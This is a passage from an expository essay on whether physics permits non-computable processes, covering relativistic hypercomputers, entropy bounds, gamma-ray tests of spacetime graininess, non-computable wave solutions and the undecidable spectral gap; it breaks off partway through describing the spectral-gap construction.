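The relativistic machine is a more serious challenge, because it relies on a theory that physicists accept. Copeland and Shagrir trace it to a 1987 lecture by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky. He imagined a mathematician who wants to know whether Fermat's conjecture, then unproved, is true. The mathematician goes into orbit on a satellite with such extreme acceleration that time passes much more slowly on board than on Earth. Meanwhile, his students and later generations of students check the conjecture case by case. István Németi proposed a similar machine at about the same time.

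David Malament and Mark Hogarth found that some solutions of Einstein's equations for gravity have the property this idea needs. In a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, a computer can run for ever by its own clock. An observer can reach, after a finite time, a point where signals from anywhere on the computer's path can arrive. One example is an idealized rotating black hole. The computer stays outside, and the observer falls in and soon reaches a second, inner horizon. By then, signals sent at any time in the outside world's endless future can have reached the observer.

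The machine consists of two ordinary computers, A, which travels with the observer, and B, which has endless time. To find out whether a program halts:

1. A writes 0, meaning "never halts", and sends the program and its input to B.
2. B runs the program, for ever if necessary.
3. If the program halts, B sends a signal, and A changes the 0 to a 1.
4. After one hour on the observer's clock, the observer reads the answer.

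Even if the program takes a trillion years to halt, the signal arrives within the hour. If the hour ends without a signal, none was sent, so the program never halts.

### Deterministic without a last step

Gandy's theorem implies that no machine that obeys his principles can do this, but it isn't obvious which principle the relativistic machine breaks. A and B are standard digital computers, their parts have a minimum size, and their signals do not travel faster than light. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that the machine breaks Gandy's first principle, which requires a rule F to produce each state from the one immediately before it.

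If the program never halts, A's answer at the end of the hour is 0, and it is final because B never sent a signal. F can't produce this final state, because it would need a state just before it in which B had completed its last step without signalling. B has no last step, just as the sequence ½, ¾, ⅞, … has no last term before 1. Adding a state called "B has ceased to exist" doesn't help, because no state comes immediately before that one either.

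Copeland and Shagrir still call the machine deterministic, because nothing in it is random and its initial state determines whether A ends up showing 0 or 1. The final 0 depends on the limit of all B's steps, not on any single step. The machine also meets Gandy's own definition, under which a device is deterministic if a complete description of its initial state determines everything it does later. His first principle is stricter, and Copeland and colleagues call its requirement "Gandy determinism".

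This is a fair objection to Gandy's claim that every discrete deterministic device satisfies his principles. His theorem still holds, because it covers only machines in which every state after the first has one immediately before it. Copeland and Shagrir also describe another counterexample to the claim, a machine designed by the mathematician Brian Davies. It performs one step of a program and builds a smaller, faster copy of itself to perform the next. The infinite series of steps can finish within a minute if matter is infinitely divisible, but Gandy's principles exclude such a machine by setting a minimum size for parts.

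Whether the relativistic machine "computes" its answer depends on the definition of computation. An algorithm in the classical sense cannot have a stage that comes after infinitely many others, but several philosophical accounts of physical computation would count the machine as computing. The choice of definition matters little here. Penrose points out that people who define computation as whatever physical objects can do would need another word for what Turing machines do, and could still ask whether nature is limited to it.

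### Objections from physics and Németi's replies

B's endless future has to fit into the observer's hour, so the later B sends its signal, the higher the signal's frequency and energy when it arrives. John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that the signal might destroy the observer. They also argued that whether such machines are possible depends on unsolved problems in general relativity, including the nature of singularities.

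Another difficulty is that a program that runs for ever may need unlimited memory. Copeland and Shagrir cite Aaronson's objection that unlimited matter and energy would seem to violate basic principles of quantum gravity. With a fixed amount of memory, however, B would be like the box of three lamps, whose whole future an ordinary program can work out. The relativistic machine can therefore do more than an ordinary program only if B can grow without limit, and it could be a counterexample to Deutsch's conjecture only if "suitably finite" includes systems that do so.

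Németi's group has replied to both objections, publishing several proposals for getting the signal through safely and one for the memory problem. They place the machine near a huge, slowly rotating black hole and maintain that it is "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles". They suggest that people might build such a computer one day. Copeland and colleagues call the replies resourceful and the subject controversial.

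### A quantum limit on the speed-up

Leron Borsten and Hyungrok Kim make a more general objection in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, from April 2026. They argue that quantum effects prevent the speed-up from ever becoming infinite. They define the speed-up as α = τ_comp/τ_obs, the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the observer. If E is roughly the highest energy that both can survive, their limit is

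ln α / τ_obs ≤ (a number of order 1) × E,

in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) both equal 1. So the speed-up can grow exponentially with the observer's time, but no faster.

The derivation is simplest in flat spacetime, where there is no gravity. If the observer and the computer both coast, the observer gains nothing. But if one twin accelerates while the other coasts, the accelerating twin has aged less by the time they meet again, so the observer should accelerate and the computer should coast. With a constant acceleration *a* for a time τ on the observer's clock, the computer gets

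τ_comp = (2/a) sinh(aτ/2),

where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. The speed-up is therefore

α = sinh(aτ/2) / (aτ/2).

At an acceleration of 1 g, the strength of gravity on the Earth's surface, this formula gives the following results.

| Observer's time | Speed-up | Computer's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05 | 1.05 years |
| 10 years | 17 | 169 years |
| 20 years | 1,470 | 29,500 years |
| 40 years | 22 million | 900 million years |

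Relativity alone sets no limit here, because a larger acceleration always gives a larger speed-up. The limit comes from the Unruh effect, a prediction of quantum field theory that an accelerating observer finds empty space warm, with a temperature T = a/2π. An observer who can survive temperatures only up to T can accelerate at no more than 2πT. Putting this value into the formula gives

α ≤ sinh(πTτ) / (πTτ) ≤ e^(πTτ), and so ln α / τ ≤ πT.

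This limit is extremely generous. At 1 g the Unruh temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ degrees above absolute zero, too small to notice. An observer who could bear an Unruh temperature of 300 kelvin, about room temperature, and the corresponding acceleration of about 7 × 10²¹ g could speed up the computer by a factor of more than e^(10¹⁴) in one second. But the factor is still finite, so the speedup doesn't solve the halting problem. If B has only a finite time, the absence of a signal means only that the program hasn't halted yet.

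Borsten and Kim find similar limits in other spacetimes. An observer on a circular path, like Pitowsky's mathematician, does worse than one who accelerates in a straight line, because the speed-up stays constant instead of growing with time. In anti-de Sitter space, which is a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, the observer feels no heat, but the computer is exposed to constant, mild heat. Particles with enough energy to destroy the computer are rare, but over an endless time one will eventually hit it.

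Black holes slowly evaporate, so the idealized black hole that lasts forever needs warm surroundings to replace the energy it loses. Those surroundings would eventually destroy the computer outside. Some black holes might stop evaporating because of a charge they carry. Borsten and Kim rely on "swampland conjectures", unproven proposals about which theories are compatible with quantum gravity, to exclude this possibility. An "extremal" black hole, with the most spin or charge it can have, has no temperature, so heat need not harm the computer. Here they rely entirely on another unproven proposal, the no-transmission principle, which implies that anyone who tries to cross the inner horizon burns up.

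They admit two kinds of exception. First, an observer who falls into a rotating black hole fast enough can reach the inner horizon in as short a time as desired, so a single fall can break the limit. The limit holds only as an average over a long time, and only because the no-transmission principle stops the observer from surviving to do it again. Second, the argument leaves out observers made purely of information. Someone whose scanned brain travelled as a light signal would experience no time on the way.

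Neither exception is enough to solve the halting problem. The warm surroundings still destroy the computer outside the black hole after a finite time, however quickly the observer falls. A scanned mind that travels to a mirror one light year away and back experiences no time, but the computer at home runs for only two years. The relativistic machine remains a real possibility only if at least one of the conjectures about quantum gravity is false and the machine's memory can grow forever.

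## Whether nature is finite and discrete

The quantum version of Gandy's theorem applies only if each region of space has finitely many distinguishable states. Logic alone cannot settle whether nature meets that condition. Many people think quantum theory has already shown that the world is discrete, but they usually run together four claims:

- A bounded region with limited energy has only finitely many distinguishable states.
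- Energy comes in separate levels.
- Space and time are grainy, with a smallest distance and a shortest time.
- The universe is a computer.

Quantum theory directly supports only the claim about energy, and only for confined systems. The electron in a hydrogen atom can only have energies of −13.6 electronvolts divided by 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, while an electron that has escaped from the atom can have any positive energy. The list of levels never ends, so separate energy levels do not mean finitely many states. A grid of points does not guarantee finitely many states either, because each point could hold a continuous quantity. Finitely many states also do not require a grid. For example, measuring an electron's spin along any axis gives one of only two results, even though the axis can point in any direction.

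### Where the limit on states comes from

The best argument for finitely many states comes from black holes. A system's entropy is roughly the logarithm of the number of quantum states it could be in. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never decreases, but if someone drops a box of gas into a black hole, the gas's entropy disappears from view. In 1972 Jacob Bekenstein proposed that a black hole has its own entropy, proportional to the area A of its horizon. Stephen Hawking's work on black-hole radiation later fixed the amount at A/(4Għ), where G is the gravitational constant, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the speed of light is set to 1.

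Bousso (2018), in *Black hole entropy and the Bekenstein bound*, explains how a limit on ordinary objects follows:

1. Lower a box of energy E and radius R slowly on a string towards a black hole of mass M. The descending box does work on whoever holds the string, so it has less energy left to add to the black hole.
2. The centre of the box can get no closer to the horizon than R, or part of the box would already be inside. Dropped from there, it adds a mass of ER/4GM.
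3. The horizon's area grows by 8πGER, so the black hole's entropy grows by 2πER/ħ.
4. The box's own entropy S has gone. If total entropy has not decreased, then S ≤ 2πER/ħ.

This is the Bekenstein bound. G has dropped out, along with everything else about the black hole, so the result concerns only the box.

Under the area bound, which Deutsch cited in 1985, no region has more entropy than a black hole with the same surface area. Otherwise, adding matter until the region collapsed into a black hole would reduce total entropy. According to *Note on Bound States and the Bekenstein Bound*, a later version, the covariant entropy bound, specifies which area to use, at least where one can treat spacetime classically.

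### The limit for a brain

A brain can be modeled as a sphere with a mass of 1.5 kg, a radius of 6.7 cm and an energy of Mc². Dividing the entropy by ln 2 converts it into bits.

| Bound | Formula | Limit for the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Bekenstein | 2πRMc / (ħ ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴² bits |
| Area | Ac³ / (4Għ ln 2) | 8 × 10⁶⁷ bits |

The area bound is much looser because it allows for any amount of mass. Reaching it would take the mass of about seven and a half Earths, and the sphere would then be a black hole. The two bounds agree at that mass.

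Both limits are far above the entropy of a real brain. About the same mass of water, 1.5 kg, has a thermodynamic entropy of about 6 × 10²⁶ bits at room temperature. The Bekenstein bound is much higher because it covers every way of filling the sphere with that much energy, and almost none of those ways would form a brain.

If the bound holds, a density matrix of finite size describes everything that could be inside the sphere at one time. The brain could still be non-computable, because the numbers in the matrix, or in the law that changes it, could be non-computable, like the frequency of the qubit that encodes the halting problem. The bound also applies only to a fixed region, and a mathematician can keep adding notebooks outside that region to store more information.

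### How good the evidence for the bounds is

Nobody has measured a system near either limit, so the case for them is theoretical. It starts from the second law for black holes. Bousso reports that Aron Wall proved this law where quantum gravity's effects are small, and that it otherwise remains a conjecture. William Unruh and Robert Wald argued that known properties of quantum fields are enough to prevent violations of the law, in which case the Bekenstein bound doesn't follow from it.

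Physicists also disagreed about what S, E and R mean. *Subsystem Entropy Exceeding Bekenstein's Bound*, by Don Page, describes electromagnetic waves in a coaxial cable. A long cable coiled into a small space can carry very long waves with very little energy, and if E includes only the energy of the waves, their entropy can exceed the bound by any factor. Bekenstein answered in *On Page's examples challenging the entropy bound* that E must cover every essential part of the system, including the cable. Bousso thinks this reply risked making the bound trivial, since hardly any complete system would come close to it. Bekenstein's requirement doesn't undermine the calculation for the brain, which already includes all of the brain's mass.

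Defining R is harder. Quantum fields extend through all of space, so a sphere around the complete system would have an infinite radius, as *Defining Entropy Bounds* points out. In *Relative entropy and the Bekenstein bound* (2008), Horacio Casini avoided this problem by taking the entropy of a region and subtracting the entropy it would have if it were empty. The difference is finite. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) says that his definitions allow a rigorous proof of one form of the bound, although other precise definitions lead to violations.

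Casini's result is good evidence that Bekenstein was partly right, but it does not establish that a region has finitely many states, because it holds within quantum field theory, which gives every region infinitely many degrees of freedom. Only the versions of the bound that involve gravity could impose a finite total, and those depend on an unfinished theory. If nature had enough kinds of particle, for example, the choice of particle could itself store unlimited information. Borsten and Kim rule this out by assuming another unproven swampland conjecture. Deutsch was right to make his use of the area bound conditional on black-hole thermodynamics being "trustworthy".

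### Continuous amplitudes and infinitely many waves

Even if the number of distinguishable states is limited, a qubit still has a continuum of states, one for each angle θ in its amplitudes cos θ and sin θ. However, nearby angles give nearly the same probabilities. Rounding θ to the nearest thousandth of a radian changes the probability of any result by at most 0.0005, so about 3,100 angles can approximate all the states to that precision. Any smaller error requires a longer but still finite list of angles.

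Quantum field theory raises a bigger difficulty, because a field in a box can vibrate in infinitely many patterns with shorter and shorter wavelengths, and each pattern can hold any number of quanta. The usual reply is that shorter waves require more energy, so a field with limited energy has only finitely many possible states. Suppose each quantum requires 1 unit of energy in the first pattern, 2 in the second, 3 in the third, and so on. With three units of energy, the field has three possible states: three quanta in the first pattern, one quantum in each of the first two patterns, or one quantum in the third. With five units or fewer, it has 19. In a passage that Calude and colleagues quote, Einstein says that a finite number of quantum numbers completely describes "a finite system with finite energy".

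A field can also be in a superposition that includes states of very high energy, as long as their amplitudes are small. But if the average energy is E, the chance of measuring an energy above a million times E is at most one in a million, and in an isolated box that chance never grows. A program can ignore states above a suitable cutoff and still get every probability within the permitted error. So a system with infinitely many states can still be simulated to any precision, as long as finitely many are enough for each level of accuracy.

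That reply assumes a box with perfect walls. In open space, the field inside an imaginary boundary is entangled with the field outside it at every scale, so the entropy of the region alone is infinite even in a vacuum. Many physicists expect gravity to remove this infinity, because probing shorter distances takes more energy, which would eventually form a black hole. Bousso cites strong evidence that the infinities cancel once one adds the entropy associated with the boundary's area. This suggests that the total is finite, though the argument again depends on quantum gravity.

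### Testing whether spacetime is grainy

If space has a grain, it might affect short waves more than long ones, just as pebbles disturb a ripple more than a long swell. Light of high energy has short wavelengths, so it might travel slightly slower or faster than other light. Physicists usually test two possibilities:

linear: v = c(1 ∓ E/E_QG)

quadratic: v = c(1 ∓ (3/2)(E/E_QG)²)

Here E is the photon's energy and E_QG is the unknown energy at which the effect would become large. A natural guess for E_QG is the Planck energy, 1.22 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where quantum gravity should become important. Gamma rays have far less energy than that, but after billions of years of travel even a tiny difference in speed could separate their arrival times.

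On 9 October 2022, light from GRB 221009A, the brightest gamma-ray burst ever seen, reached the Earth after about two billion years. In *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A*, Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 64,000 of its photons recorded by a mountain observatory in Sichuan. They sorted the photons into ten groups with median energies from 0.35 to 1.6 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV) and checked whether the burst rose and faded later in some groups than in others. They found no significant delay.

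Hua, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Lorentz Invariance Violation at High Energies Using LHAASO Observations of GRB221009A*, included photons of up to 13 TeV. If photons' speed depended on their energy, the burst would be smeared out, so they tried many corrections to the arrival times to find the one that made the burst sharpest. By their formula, a linear effect at the Planck energy would delay a 1 TeV photon from this burst by 5.9 seconds, while a quadratic effect would delay it by less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, which is too short to detect.

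The newest test uses photon decay rather than arrival times. If high-energy photons travelled faster than ordinary light, they would decay into other particles or split into photons of lower energy, so detecting them from far away limits how much faster they can travel. *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2026) reports photons of up to 3,700 TeV from a double star about 29,000 light years away. The limit depends heavily on two photons above 2,500 TeV, but the expected number from all other sources in that range was only about 0.014.

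These are the lowest values of E_QG that each analysis allows, as multiples of the Planck energy:

| Analysis | Linear, slower light | Linear, faster light | Quadratic, slower light | Quadratic, faster light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, 2024 | 8 | 9 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hua and colleagues, 2025 | 17 | 11 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cao and colleagues, 2026 | not tested | 2.2 million | not tested | 0.014 |

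Hua and colleagues also give more cautious linear limits of 12 and 9. *Multi-TeV Gamma Rays from GRB 221009A* (2025) reports that another analysis of the same burst found limits of 5.9 and 6.2.

All the arrival-time tests share a weakness, because the source might not emit photons of every energy at the same moment. *Minimal-length kinematics of coherent light and a proposed two-color vacuum chronoscopy* (2026) notes that the strongest limits from an earlier burst, GRB 090510, depend on an assumed pattern of emission. Song and Ma (2025), in *Lorentz Invariance Violation from Gamma-Ray Bursts*, claim to have found an effect. From 17 photons in ten bursts, they reject a constant speed of light at 3.1 standard deviations and put E_QG at 3 × 10¹⁷ GeV, about a fortieth of the Planck energy. Their account requires the sources to emit high-energy photons earlier than low-energy ones. *Monte Carlo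 simulation of GRB data to test Lorentz-invariance violation* (2025) concludes that delays inside the bursts might explain the data instead, and that more bursts are needed to distinguish the two explanations.

Song and Ma's value is hard to reconcile with GRB 221009A. It implies that photons of 1.6 TeV should arrive about five minutes later than photons of 0.35 TeV, whereas the limits of Cao and colleagues allow a lag of only about a second. To hide the effect, the source would have had to emit each of the ten groups early by exactly the right amount.

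### Which discrete models survive

The tests exclude models in which the speed of light changes in proportion to the light's energy, with E_QG near the Planck energy. *The first 10 years of the HAWC Gamma-Ray Observatory* (2025) concludes from the observatory's null results that quantum gravity either preserves relativity's symmetry or breaks it only at much higher energies.

However, the observations don't rule out an ordinary grid, because its effect on the speed of light is quadratic in the wavenumber. Along a row of points a distance *a* apart, each linked to its neighbours, a wave of wavenumber *k* travels at about c(1 − (ka)²/8). The limit of Hua and colleagues then requires *a* to be less than about 5 × 10⁻²⁸ metres. That is nearly 30 million times the Planck length, the scale at which most physicists would expect to find a grain. The much stricter result from Cygnus X-3 doesn't tighten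 this limit, because a grid of this kind slows light down.

Some discrete models predict no such effect. In causal set theory, which Rafael Sorkin and others developed, spacetime consists of separate events scattered at random, and the basic relation between them is which events can influence which. A random scatter looks statistically the same to observers moving at different speeds, whereas a regular grid does not. The theory is therefore consistent with relativity and gives no reason to expect the speed of light to vary with energy.

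Gandy's theorem is hard to apply to causal sets. In relativity, two events far apart in space and time can have almost no interval between them if a light ray nearly connects them. An event in an unlimited causal set therefore has infinitely many nearest neighbours, some extremely distant. A law that depended on all of them would not be local in Gandy's sense, so his theorem would not show that it is computable.

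### Zuse's universe

Konrad Zuse, who built the first working general-purpose digital computer in 1941, went beyond the claim that nature is discrete. In his book *Rechnender Raum* (1969), he proposed that the universe is a cellular automaton, like the Game of Life but with different rules. Particles would be patterns that move across the grid. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft has called Life "the perfect example of a toy universe". Deutsch and Seth Lloyd suggest that the universe is a quantum computer instead.

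Copeland and colleagues think Zuse's thesis is false. Its defenders would have to derive all known physics from a single computation, find experimental evidence of that computation, and explain what hardware carries it out. The hardware can't be made of electrons or anything else in known physics, because those are supposed to be products of the computation. Max Tegmark proposes that the hardware consists of abstract mathematical objects, but Copeland and colleagues object that such objects never change, and a computation is a series of changes.

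The objection about hardware seems less serious than the other two. Every fundamental theory leaves something unexplained, and a physicist could accept that the world follows an automaton's rules without believing that anything runs them. The world would still be computable if the rules met conditions like Gandy's.

Quantum experiments pose a more specific problem for an automaton like Life. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles violate Bell inequalities, which are limits on how closely the results could agree if each depended only on local causes. Bentzen, Del Santo and Gisin (2025), in *Naturalistic intuitionism for physics*, list three plausible ways to avoid concluding that the results are random: hidden faster-than-light signals, many worlds, or "superdeterminism", in which the Big Bang fixed every detail, including the experimenters' choices. If an automaton has a single definite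 state and no faster-than-light influences, superdeterminism is the only one of these available. A quantum cellular automaton avoids the problem because its cells can be entangled.

### Gisin's finite-information physics

Nicolas Gisin and Flavio Del Santo don't require a grid, but they deny that physical quantities have infinitely many definite digits. Specifying a typical real number takes an infinite amount of information, and they doubt that a finite volume of space can hold it. In their theory, only some of a quantity's digits are definite at any given time. Each binary digit has a "propensity" *q*, a fraction from 0 to 1 that measures its tendency to become 1. If *q* is 0 or 1, the digit is already definite, and if *q* is ½, it is completely open.

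A digit with propensity *q* carries 1 − H(q) bits of information, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). A settled digit carries one bit and an open one carries none. Suppose a particle's position begins 0.101, its next digit has a propensity of 9/10, and all later digits are open. The position then carries about 3.53 bits. Gisin and Del Santo require this total to be finite for every physical quantity.

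This makes even classical physics indeterministic. In a chaotic system that doubles small differences at every step, the tenth digit of the starting position may determine what happens ten steps later. If that digit has no value yet, neither does the outcome. The 2025 paper bases this idea on intuitionism, a kind of mathematics in which an infinite sequence can be unfinished. L. E. J. Brouwer, who founded intuitionism, thought a mind creates such sequences. Bentzen and colleagues replace the mind with nature, which produces new digits at random over time.

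The proposal is a postulate, because no measurement reveals infinitely many digits and so the older picture fits experiments equally well. Bentzen and colleagues also find it "entirely plausible" that a Turing machine could simulate all physical phenomena if the universe contains only finite information. They say this follows, in theory, from Church's thesis, but that thesis is only about what people can calculate by following rules.

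Finite information doesn't guarantee computability either. Suppose a quantity gains one new digit every second, and the *n*th digit has a propensity of 9/10 to be 1 if the *n*th program halts and 1/10 if it doesn't. Each propensity is a simple fraction, and all the digits not yet due can have a propensity of ½, so the quantity always contains a finite amount of information. Yet no program can calculate the probabilities of its future digits, because such a program would solve the halting problem.

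## Whether known physical laws produce non-computable behaviour

Philosophers and physicists invented most of the non-computable laws described so far to show what is logically possible. But several mathematical results seem to show that laws physicists already use, or might soon adopt, produce non-computable behaviour. Penrose specifically needs a single finite system that does something within a finite time that no program can calculate.

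### Each step and the whole future

A question is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it. Such questions can arise about a system even if a program can calculate its every step, as with an ordinary computer that has unlimited memory. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* gives the example of Turing machines that people have designed on paper using colliding billiard balls. The paper calls the non-computability of their long-term behaviour "routine", because a program can still calculate the state of the balls at any given time.

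Stephen Wolfram made a similar point in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985). In his view, one can always work out what a physical system does by simulating every step, and much of theoretical physics is a search for shortcuts. For example, if a planet follows a fixed ellipse, a formula gives its position in a thousand years, so there is no need to simulate the years in between. If a system has no shortcut, one can learn about its distant future only by simulating it, and no simulation can complete an infinite number of steps.

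These questions, too, are undecidable only if the system has unlimited room. Wolpert and Korbel mention Rule 110, a one-dimensional relative of the Game of Life, which can do everything a universal Turing machine can if its row of cells is infinite. With a fixed number of cells, it must eventually repeat a state, as the box of three lamps does.

### A wave with a non-computable height

In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found what looks like a much more direct counterexample. They described a wave in three-dimensional space that starts with a computable shape and obeys the ordinary wave equation, but whose height at a certain later time is not computable.

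Boche and Pohl (2022), in *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, use a version in which the wave starts at rest and is the same in every direction. Let q(r) be its starting height at distance *r* from the centre, and suppose that it travels one unit of distance per unit of time. The height at the centre at time *t* is then

u(t) = q(t) + t·q′(t),

where q′ is the slope of q. Everything that starts at distance *t* and moves inwards reaches the centre at the same moment, and this focusing can turn a tiny but steep ripple into a tall one.

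The height at the centre therefore depends on a slope, and John Myhill had shown in 1971 that a computable function can have a continuous slope that is not computable. One way to build such a function is to run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and add a ripple to q whenever one of them halts. If program *n* is the *k*th to halt, its ripple is

2⁻ⁿ⁻ᵏ sin(2ᵏ(r − 2π)).

The ripple is never higher than 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵏ, but its slope at r = 2π is 1/2ⁿ. Suppose that programs 5, 2, 9 and 3 are the first to halt, and program 1 is the thousandth.

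| Order of halting | Program | Greatest height of ripple | Slope at r = 2π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| 3rd | 9 | 1/4,096 | 1/512 |
| 4th | 3 | 1/128 | 1/8 |
| 1,000th | 1 | less than 10⁻³⁰¹ | 1/2 |

A program can calculate q to any precision, because all the ripples after the *k*th add up to less than 1/2ᵏ. It can wait for enough programs to halt and ignore the rest. It can't calculate the slope in this way, because a ripple that is far too small to notice may still add ½. The total slope at r = 2π is a number whose *n*th binary digit is 1 exactly when program *n* halts. At time 2π, the height at the centre is 2π times that number, so it isn't computable either. (To keep the wave within a finite region, one can make the ripples fade smoothly to nothing further away from r = 2π.)

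Pour-El and Richards (2017) state the general rule in *The First Main Theorem and Its Applications*, a chapter of their book first published in 1989. Roughly, an operation preserves computability exactly when it is bounded, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how much it can magnify a small change in its input. Taking a slope is unbounded, because a ripple can be arbitrarily steep however small its height.

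Waves on a string don't have this problem. If a string starts at rest with shape *f*, its height at position *x* and time *t* is the average of f(x + t) and f(x − t), which doesn't depend on the slope of *f*. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (2026) shows that a program can even calculate the wave efficiently in one dimension, given suitable descriptions of the starting data.

### Why the wave does not make a computer

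Weihrauch and Zhong (2002), in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*, reply that the result depends on how one measures the closeness of two waves. Two waves that differ only by the thousandth ripple in the table are almost identical if one compares only their heights, but not if one also compares their slopes. Weihrauch and Zhong prove that a program given ever better approximations to both the heights and the slopes of the starting wave can calculate the later heights to any precision. By that standard, Pour-El and Richards's starting wave is itself not computable.

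Weihrauch and Zhong also prove that the solution is computable in Sobolev spaces, where the closeness of two waves depends on their average differences in height and slope rather than the largest difference. This measure is natural for physics because it is closely related to energy. The difference between two waves is itself a wave, and the wave equation conserves its energy, so two waves that start close, as measured by the energy of their difference, stay equally close.

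In a message to a mailing list for logicians, Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, considered three ways of using the wave to compute something that a Turing machine can't:

- Prepare the starting wave exactly. This would mean checking infinitely many conditions, and measurements can guarantee only finitely many.
- Prepare a series of waves whose heights get closer and closer to the right ones. Their slopes could still be wrong, so the later waves need not settle down to anything.
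- Prepare a series of waves whose heights and slopes both get closer to the right ones. The later waves would then approach the non-computable answer, but no program can list the slopes to aim for.

Weihrauch concluded that such a machine was very unlikely. This seems right, because in the example above, an engineer who knew what slope to give the wave at r = 2π would already have the answers to the halting problem.

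Boche and Pohl show that no program can tell whether a starting wave will have a computable outcome. Take a starting wave with a non-computable outcome and multiply all its heights by a computable number λ from 0 to 1. The outcome is computable if λ is 0 and non-computable otherwise. A program that could recognise the computable cases could therefore recognise when λ is exactly 0. No program can do this, because a nonzero digit might appear after any number of zeros. Boche and Pohl add that a human can "certainly" solve a related problem, finding a limit on how steep a function gets, "by creative work", but this assumes the ability that Penrose has to prove people have.

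The wave is confined to a finite region, but it isn't discrete, because it needs infinitely many ripples, each finer than the last. If the first ripple measures a metre from crest to crest, the 35th is narrower than an atom, so no wave in ordinary matter could include it. A wave with only finitely many of these ripples is computable.

Quantum theory removes the problem in another way, because an isolated quantum system evolves unitarily and so never magnifies the difference between two states. Weihrauch reports a proof by Zhong that the evolution of a single quantum particle under an external force is computable. *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics* (Pratt, 2008) cites a 1983 theorem by John Baez that covers any number of particles interacting through electrical forces, which govern most of the behaviour of electrons and atomic nuclei in chemistry. The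 theorem doesn't cover the collapse of superpositions, where Penrose expects non-computability to enter.

### Sums over possible spacetimes

Quantum gravity offers a more serious candidate. *Computability and Physical Theories* (Geroch and Hartle 2018, written in 1986) compares computable numbers with measurable ones. A number is measurable if a technician could find it to within any chosen error by following a finite set of instructions, starting from raw materials. In a theory where metal is perfectly continuous, for example, the technician could measure π by turning a disc on a lathe and dividing its circumference by its diameter. The technician can't use a pair of rods already cut to a special ratio, because then every number would be measurable.

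Every computable number is measurable, because a technician could build a computer and run the right program. Geroch and Hartle argue that every measurable number specified by a familiar theory is also computable, because a computer can solve the theory's equations numerically. Their argument does not cover measured constants such as the strength of the electromagnetic force, because present theories do not specify their values.

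They think quantum gravity could be different. In one approach, the theory predicts the value of a quantity A by averaging over every possible geometry G of a four-dimensional universe:

⟨A⟩ = Σ A[G] e^(−I[G]) / Σ e^(−I[G]).

Here A[G] is the value of the quantity in geometry G, and I[G], the "action", determines how much weight that geometry gets. To approximate the average, a computer could:

1. take *n* points and list every way of joining them into four-dimensional counterparts of triangles;
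2. discard the results that do not form a proper four-dimensional space;
3. discard duplicates, so that each kind of space appears only once;
4. calculate the average over all possible lengths of the edges, and repeat with a larger *n*.

The difficulty is in discarding the duplicates, since topologists have proved that no program can always tell whether two such constructions are versions of the same space. Nabutovsky and Ben-Av (1992), in *Noncomputability Arising In Dynamical Triangulation Model Of Four-Dimensional Quantum Gravity*, similarly found that no program can list, for every four-dimensional space and every N, all the ways of building that space from at most N pieces. Penrose has cited the topologists' theorem, imagining superpositions of different spacetimes, as a reason to suspect that the universe is not computable.

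Geroch and Hartle caution that this proves little. Another method of calculation might work, or the averages might approach a computable number even if no program can calculate every average in the sequence. The correct theory might count duplicates instead of discarding them, its measurable quantities might not be averages of this kind, or quantum gravity might not involve such sums. The list of constructions is also finite for any fixed *n*, so the theorem rules out only a single program that works for every *n*.

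The sum describes the whole universe, not a finite system inside it. But if quantum gravity specified a non-computable value for something like the strength of a force, the behaviour of every atom could depend on that value, much as the qubit's behaviour depends on a frequency that encodes the halting problem. Geroch and Hartle think such a theory would be "merely an inconvenience". Physicists could still test it, but they might need one new mathematical idea to calculate a prediction to within 1 per cent and another to reach 0.1 per cent. No accepted theory specifies a non-computable value of this kind.

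### How the spectral gap encodes the halting problem

The best-known recent result concerns the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest possible energy and the next. Whether a material has a gap strongly affects its behaviour at low temperatures. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that no program can always tell from a description of the forces between neighbouring particles whether a gap exists.

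They consider a square grid of L × L quantum particles, with the same forces acting at every point. Each particle has a fixed, finite number of distinguishable states. The system is "gapped" if it has a single lowest-energy state and if, for every sufficiently large L, the gap is at least some fixed positive amount. It is "gapless" if the possible energies just above the lowest one merge into a continuous range as L grows without limit. For each whole number *n*, Cubitt and colleagues describe a set of forces that makes the grid gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input *n*, and gapless if it doesn't. The construction works as follows:

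1. The digits of *n* appear as an angle in the description of the forces. If *n* is 5, which is 101 in binary, the angle is 0.101 of a full turn, or 225 degrees.
2. A quantum algorithm recovers the digits from this angle, and the universal Turing machine then runs on them.
3. The particles don't carry out this computation over time. Instead, the lowest-energy state contains the computation's whole history, as a superposition of all its steps.
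4. The forces give some extra energy to the halted state, so halting raises the lowest energy. But in a long history the halted state is only a small part of the superposition, and as the computation gets more room the effect shrinks towards zero.
5. To prevent this, the forces also arrange the particles into a pattern of tiles that never repeats but contains squares of many sizes. Each square has its own copy of the computation along one edge. If the machine halts, the number of squares large enough to show it grows with the area of the grid, so the extra energy grows without limit.
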